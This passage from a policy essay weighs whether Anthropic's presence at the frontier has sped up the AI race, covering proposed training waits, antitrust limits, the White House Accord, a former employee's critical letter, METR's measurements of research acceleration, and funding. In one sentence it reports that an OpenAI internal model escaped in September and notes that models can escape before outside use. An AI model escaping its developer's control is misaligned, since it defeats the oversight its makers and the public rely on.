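Waiting also gains the world very little time if Anthropic waits alone and a rival is close behind, because the rival can reach the milestone first.

### Is a small step worth taking?

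Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, thought the 14 days were almost too little for words. He had compared Amodei's September essay to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and proposing to slow down to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop. After the November essay, he decided that he should have said 85. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. If nothing progresses during the waits, they add up to

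6 × 14 = 84 days.

Häggström chose assumptions that favor Anthropic, and Lifland's estimate for a different endpoint is four weeks, a third as long as Häggström's. Much of the difference probably arises because research continues during the waits.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei wants longer waits but won't adopt them unless his rivals have to. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. But Amodei's position is consistent with his own theory. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic could lose the lead that he thinks gives it influence by waiting 60 to 90 days alone. That doesn't explain why the wait had to be as short as 14 days, since Anthropic could have tried 30 and still stayed close to the front.

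Lifland, who also wants a much longer slowdown, sees some value in 14 days as practice. Companies train models in stages, so Anthropic will have to decide when training ends and the 14 days begin. It will also have to stop its researchers from secretly using the new model to save time, and evaluators will have to work out how to check this. A 90-day law would raise the same questions with more money at stake, so it would help to have answers beforehand.

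The danger is that 14 days becomes the standard. A rival that also waits 14 days can say it has matched the most careful company in the industry, and a lobbyist can tell Congress that even Anthropic thought two weeks was enough. Anthropic could reduce this danger by publishing what it learns and saying when it will lengthen the wait.

### The antitrust problem

Anthropic was free to take both November measures alone. The second step of the plan, coordination among companies, is legally harder because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A promise among companies to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement, and a concern for safety doesn't easily excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, despite its argument that cheap work would endanger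 the public.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). TechSpot says Altman's support for Amodei's proposal helped trigger the suit.

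Several executives saying the same thing in public doesn't prove that they agreed to do it. The charge is also odd because the companies hadn't settled on any common limit. But the suit could make their lawyers more cautious, and plaintiffs can quote more from a detailed proposal such as Pachocki's than from a general wish to slow down.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies talk about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both are right, because a company can improve its own tests without permission but can't negotiate a joint limit on training without legal risk. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to pause would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying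 the law rather than an agreement with one another.

### The White House Accord and the proposed law

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The commitments are voluntary, as Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also reports.

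Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. If so, within three weeks part of his first step had reached companies that hadn't volunteered for it. The Accord may improve oversight, but it doesn't limit the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg and Huang had both rejected a coordinated slowdown earlier that month, and they probably wouldn't have backed an agreement that required one.

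The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Amodei's November proposals for legislation go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Evaluators and the waiting period would be compulsory. The government could block a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it.

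That power over internal use matters because a model can speed up AI research, or escape, before anyone outside the company has used it. The OpenAI model that escaped in September was an internal one. Lifland supports giving the government this power despite the "many huge problems" he expects, because he trusts the companies even less to judge their own risks. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the new rules. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic's policy work, strongly agrees.

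## Has Anthropic's place at the frontier sped up the race?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delays Anthropic adopted in November gain between a few days and a few weeks. Anthropic has been training large models since 2022, and if its presence has brought dangerous capabilities forward by even three months, the delays make up for only a small part of that. Dario Amodei concedes that Anthropic's presence speeds up the race but doesn't say by how much, and whether his strategy lowers the total risk depends on the size of that effect.

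### From near the frontier to the front

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on capabilities at all. In an early interview, its leaders said they shouldn't race ahead, build models much bigger than other organizations' models, or create excitement about giant models. They wanted models close enough to the best for realistic safety research. In 2022 they acted on this by keeping the first Claude for research instead of releasing it.

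Anthropic still described its aim this way in March 2023, but it was telling investors about a more ambitious plan. The next month, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best at the time. Anthropic predicted in the document that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks. Anthropic has often claimed that its later releases lead in at least one area. Zarkesh writes that by 2026 the company had come to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

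There was also less reason to hold Claude back after ChatGPT caught the public's attention in November 2022, because one more good chatbot would add less to the excitement. But this explains only why Anthropic started selling Claude. It could have gone on selling the second-best model, and some people thought it had promised to.

### What did Anthropic promise?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, got the more detailed impression that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to raise the standard. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested in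 Anthropic, reportedly understood the policy the same way.

Some Anthropic employees said in 2024 that the company had never committed to not advancing the state of the art, though that was a fair description of its priorities a couple of years earlier. One employee who had studied the strategy before joining never got the impression that Anthropic would hold back in this way, and had understood the plan as a vaguer one to think carefully about when to release models.

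Nobody has produced a document containing the promise, and Anthropic's 2023 statement of its strategy doesn't include it. The fundraising document is evidence against the promise, but it doesn't quite contradict Branwen's version, since a company could build a huge lead in private and sell only its second-best model. The first two Claude models fit Branwen's version well, because neither was as good as GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus didn't fit it, and Anthropic announced no change of policy when it released the model.

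The record doesn't prove that Anthropic broke a promise. But several people with money or influence came away with the same reassuring belief, most likely because Amodei said something that a reasonable listener would take for a policy. He may have been describing his intentions at the time. Either way, the belief helped Anthropic when it was asking worried people for money and approval, and the company seems to have done little to correct it.

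### A letter to former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers, and journalists. He addressed his November 26 letter to his former colleagues.

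Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He sees this as the source of the problem, because people who trust their own good intentions come to see staying ahead as a good deed. It disturbed him that Anthropic needed such a strong case before it would risk falling behind. He gives two examples of Anthropic setting aside safety policies because of competition. It ended its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't, and it reversed its decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store a business customer's conversations.

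He believes the company's incentive to think badly of its rivals also affects individuals. Someone whose identity rests on being altruistic finds it very uncomfortable to think that their work does harm. He says he was proud of his work and realized only after he left how far he had been reasoning toward the answer he wanted.

He credits Anthropic with a lot, including its alignment research, its work on regulation, and the recent delays and embedded evaluators. He still finds its net effect hard to justify. In his view it has sped up the race in three ways:

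- by pushing the frontier itself;
- by giving Chinese developers a strong model to distill;
- by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

Zarkesh is more worried about a fourth effect, that Anthropic's hawkish attitude to its competitors and China has held back cooperation. His test case is OpenAI's recent decision to publish the perplexity of its models, which labs normally guard closely. He calls this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He grants that OpenAI may expect to benefit from limits based on perplexity, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But there are reasonable objections to every way of pacing the industry, so a company that distrusts its rivals can always find one, and it may not be able to tell whether it is objecting out of concern for safety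 or to protect its lead.

Thompson (2026), a business analyst, had made a similar observation in June in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He thinks Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. He presents this as a strength. The mechanism is more believable because a critic of the strategy and an analyst of the business both describe it.

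Anthropic may have a selfish reason to believe it is the safest company to have in front, but the belief could still be true. Zarkesh saw Anthropic's decisions from inside, so he is a good witness to how the company persuaded itself to go faster. His evidence about what drives OpenAI and Google is weaker, and he doesn't name a decision that either of them made because of Anthropic.

### What Anthropic gave up

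In his November essay, published four days after the letter, Amodei answers this kind of criticism, though he isn't replying to Zarkesh. He says that Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage the tension between leading and accelerating, that it has surely done so imperfectly, and that at many points it gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He also assumes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. If that is right, the field would have advanced without Anthropic, and the company is responsible only for any acceleration it added.

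Bau's best example of a sacrifice is the delay of the Mythos models. In *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) praised the delay in April as idealism winning out during a cutthroat contest with OpenAI, when there was "real money to be made". Bau expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press for the delay to end quickly.

But giving up revenue doesn't necessarily slow research. Anthropic gave its own staff access to Mythos while withholding it from most customers, and a chart of code contributed per employee in Anthropic's June post marks the start of that internal access as a milestone. If Mythos helped build its successors during those months, the delay slowed Anthropic's sales but not its research. It may even have left more computing power for research, since fewer customers were using the model. The delay also gave rivals less to distill, which is a real benefit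 but a separate one from slowing the frontier.

The first Claude is a better example. Anthropic held it back in 2022, which probably delayed the chatbot boom by some months, until OpenAI started it. The November pretraining delay that Lotz reported also slightly slows the research itself.

### Who leads the rankings?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter of November 11 gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, a record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the record with 169. Since September 2024 the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a jump of 5 points was worth

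5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of ordinary progress. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

A crude test is to remove Anthropic's models from these figures and see how much later the best remaining model reaches the same score. By this measure, Anthropic's model that scored 174 moved the frontier forward by four months of progress, but without Anthropic, a model that good would have arrived about eight days later.

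The test assumes that OpenAI would have released the same model on the same day if Anthropic hadn't existed. If OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Anthropic, the eight-day estimate is too low. If Anthropic's best researchers would otherwise have worked at OpenAI, OpenAI might have released the model sooner, which would mean Anthropic slowed the field down.

Anthropic also has not always led. Claude 3 Opus briefly took first place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, in March 2024, and OpenAI and Google have topped various rankings since. Counting first places would be misleading anyway, because rankings reflect when companies release models, not when they develop them. Amodei says Anthropic led by several months in February 2026, when no outsider could have seen that lead on a chart. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Epoch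 had no official score for Mythos at the time of writing, and that outside estimates put it on the existing trend.

### Is Anthropic's research getting faster?

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether its place at the frontier had sped up the race. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) summarizes their finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. The report's timing was embarrassing, but the report doesn't show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's call to slow down, because most of the period METR measured came before his September essay.

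Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

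When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The difference matters because a company that starts from behind can double its pace without advancing the frontier. Suppose the leading rival scores 160 and gains 14 points a year, while Anthropic scores 153 and gains 28. Anthropic would need six months to catch up, and until then its extra speed wouldn't improve the world's best model.

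Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A company might do this either to avoid speeding up the field or to protect its lead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

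Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic. Each engineer was contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes two further tests. In one, Claude had to make training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved 52x a year later. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speedup.

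For the other test, Anthropic chose 129 moments when human researchers had taken a poor next step, and Mythos Preview suggested a better one in 64% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test doesn't measure how often the model would have replaced a good decision with a worse one.

Faster coding speeds up research by much less than the headline figure, because the rest of the work still takes as long as it did. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a project and becomes eight times faster. The whole project then goes

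1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 8) ≈ 1.5 times

as fast. That is in the same region as METR's estimate, so the two sets of figures don't conflict.

None of this shows how Anthropic affected the rest of the field, and there are other explanations for faster progress there. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best-documented acceleration of recent years therefore started at a rival, since OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024, five months before Anthropic released its own.

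### Money

Anthropic has grown very fast. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that it raised $124 million in its first funding round in May 2021, and was valued at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested a slowdown. It was then valued at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). After its first day of trading in November, the company was worth nearly ten times its September 2025 valuation.

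Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly. Fortune reported in 2025 that the company was on course for almost $10 billion a year, more than ten times its 2024 revenue, and was ahead of OpenAI and Google among business customers by some measures. By September 2026 it had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) concluded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man asking everyone to slow down ran the company that was "currently winning".

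The money buys computing power, including the $500 billion of deals that Nathan Calvin complained about. Anthropic's commercial success is meant to show that AI companies can afford to be careful, but it also shows investors that frontier models are profitable, which probably encourages them to fund other labs too.

On the other hand, a customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude moves revenue from one frontier company to another without adding to the total. Anthropic's growth would measure how much it sped up the race only if its customers would otherwise have bought no AI at all.

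### How rivals reacted

Anthropic unintentionally hurried a rival in at least one well-documented case. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI had heard rumors a year earlier that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then decided to release their own, ChatGPT, within weeks. Anthropic had kept Claude unreleased for fear of starting a race, but knowledge of its existence helped to start one anyway. OpenAI had the technology and would surely have released something similar before long, so Anthropic perhaps sped up the race by a few months.

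Rivals have also copied Anthropic's products. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software and data. OpenAI adopted it four months later, and Google followed within weeks. In February 2025 Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a programming agent that runs in a terminal. OpenAI had a similar tool by April and Google by June. The protocol is as clear a case of influence as interpretability, because OpenAI and Google said they were adopting it. The coding tools are a weaker case, because every lab could see that programmers would pay for agents.

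Anthropic's own allegations support Zarkesh's point about distillation. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The three companies could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, so Anthropic's contribution is only whatever they learned from Claude that they couldn't have learned from ChatGPT.

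Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of safety frameworks should judge these cases by the same standard. Rivals can copy useful products at least as easily as safety practices, and they have more reason to do so.

### Where would the people and the money have gone?

If Anthropic had never existed, many of its founders would presumably have stayed at OpenAI, where they were already building large models, or joined another lab. The scaling work that made them famous predates Anthropic, so it doesn't count as an effect of the company. Much of the money would also have gone to rivals. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first funding round, thinks the founders would have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms. The case that rivals would have used the same resources is strongest for chips. When chips are scarce, other companies buy whatever Anthropic doesn't, although Anthropic's orders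 also encourage manufacturers to make more.

Some people, though, started working on frontier AI only because of Anthropic. Zarkesh joined largely because he believed in its mission. Amodei cites recruits drawn by Anthropic's responsible practices as evidence that the race to the top works, but those who would never have worked for OpenAI are also evidence that Anthropic brought more people into the race.

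A small example shows how much depends on this. Imagine three labs of equal size, one of which is Anthropic. If it had never existed, a share *m* of its people and money would have gone to the other two in equal parts, but with less competition each would have tried less hard by a share *d*. Each rival's effort, compared with its effort today, would then be

(1 + *m*/2)(1 − *d*)

Anthropic has sped up its rivals only if this is less than 1. That requires *d* to be more than 14% if a third of Anthropic's resources would otherwise have gone to rivals, and more than 33% if all of its resources would have. Nobody knows that share or *d*. The example also leaves out Anthropic's own models, which speed up the field whenever they are the best.

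A fair comparison would have to estimate *m* and *d* from evidence. For *m*, somebody could ask Anthropic's staff and investors what they would have done otherwise, and check the answers against where departing staff go. For *d*, the best evidence would be OpenAI's and Google's internal records of why they moved a launch or enlarged a training run. The comparison would also have to count anything Anthropic did to slow the field, such as alarming officials about Mythos, and date models by when they were finished, not when they were released.

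The government's June order against Fable 5 created a rough test of whether rivals ease off when Anthropic is weaker. As Thompson recounts, the order led Anthropic to shut off its two strongest models for every customer for almost three weeks, until July 1. Rivals' records from those weeks would show whether any of them eased off. But labs plan training runs months ahead, and everyone expected the models to return, so even a careful study might find no effect. The pretraining delay gives a longer window, from November to January, and by then evaluators should be able to see whether OpenAI uses the time to slow down or to catch up.
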